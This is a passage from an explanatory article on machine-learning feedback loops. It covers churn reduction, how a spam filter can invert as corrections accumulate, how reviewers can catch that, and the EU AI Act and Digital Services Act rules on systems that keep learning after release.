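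Keeping the old model in use can also limit sudden changes. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, combine the predictions of the old and new versions. On images, text and tabular data, this prevented more new mistakes after updates than existing methods did. They tested ordinary updates, not feedback loops. A simple average would be useless against an inverted filter, because the two filters' predictions would cancel out on every message.

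Keeping old, representative training data protects against inversion, but the protection can fail as corrections accumulate. Suppose the engineers keep the original 10,000 correctly labelled messages and add 200 corrections after every round. Among the original messages without a link to a new website, 5,950 are legitimate and 150 are spam. Each round adds another 150 spam messages without such a link. After 39 rounds, spam outnumbers legitimate mail in this group, and the filter starts to junk everything. The engineers can prevent this by also adding a random sample of ordinary mail in each round.

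People can also review the training data before each update, but checking individual labels wouldn't prevent an inversion, because all 200 corrections are labelled correctly. A reviewer would have to notice that 75% of the corrections are spam, compared with 40% of all mail, or that none of the labels agree with the current filter when about 98% should.

Reviewers need help finding doubtful cases in a large data set. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) proposes training a second model on a random resample of the same data and sending people the cases on which the two models disagree. On eight chemistry data sets, these disagreements identified predictions that retraining would change better than a single model's uncertainty did. Both models can still make the same mistake if it is in the labels they learned from.

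### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act makes controlling feedback loops a legal duty for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. It also requires high-risk systems to be resilient to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). High-risk systems include many of those used in lending, hiring, education, policing and medical devices, but not normally an ordinary spam filter or music recommender.

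The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The duty does not apply to a system released before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If retraining counts as such a change, the duty could apply to an older model that its owner retrains every month. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

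The Act leaves the technical details to standards, and the postponement happened partly because those standards were late. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle" but defines neither term. They also note that the Act covers whole systems, while most research tests individual models. The difference matters because tests of individual models can miss hidden loops, such as the one between headline clicks and font size.

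For recommenders, the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. This lets people leave a loop that learns their individual tastes. The people who choose such a feed aren't a fair comparison group for the platform, because they may differ from those who don't. Loops can also form without profiling, since a list of the most popular videos can make those videos more popular.
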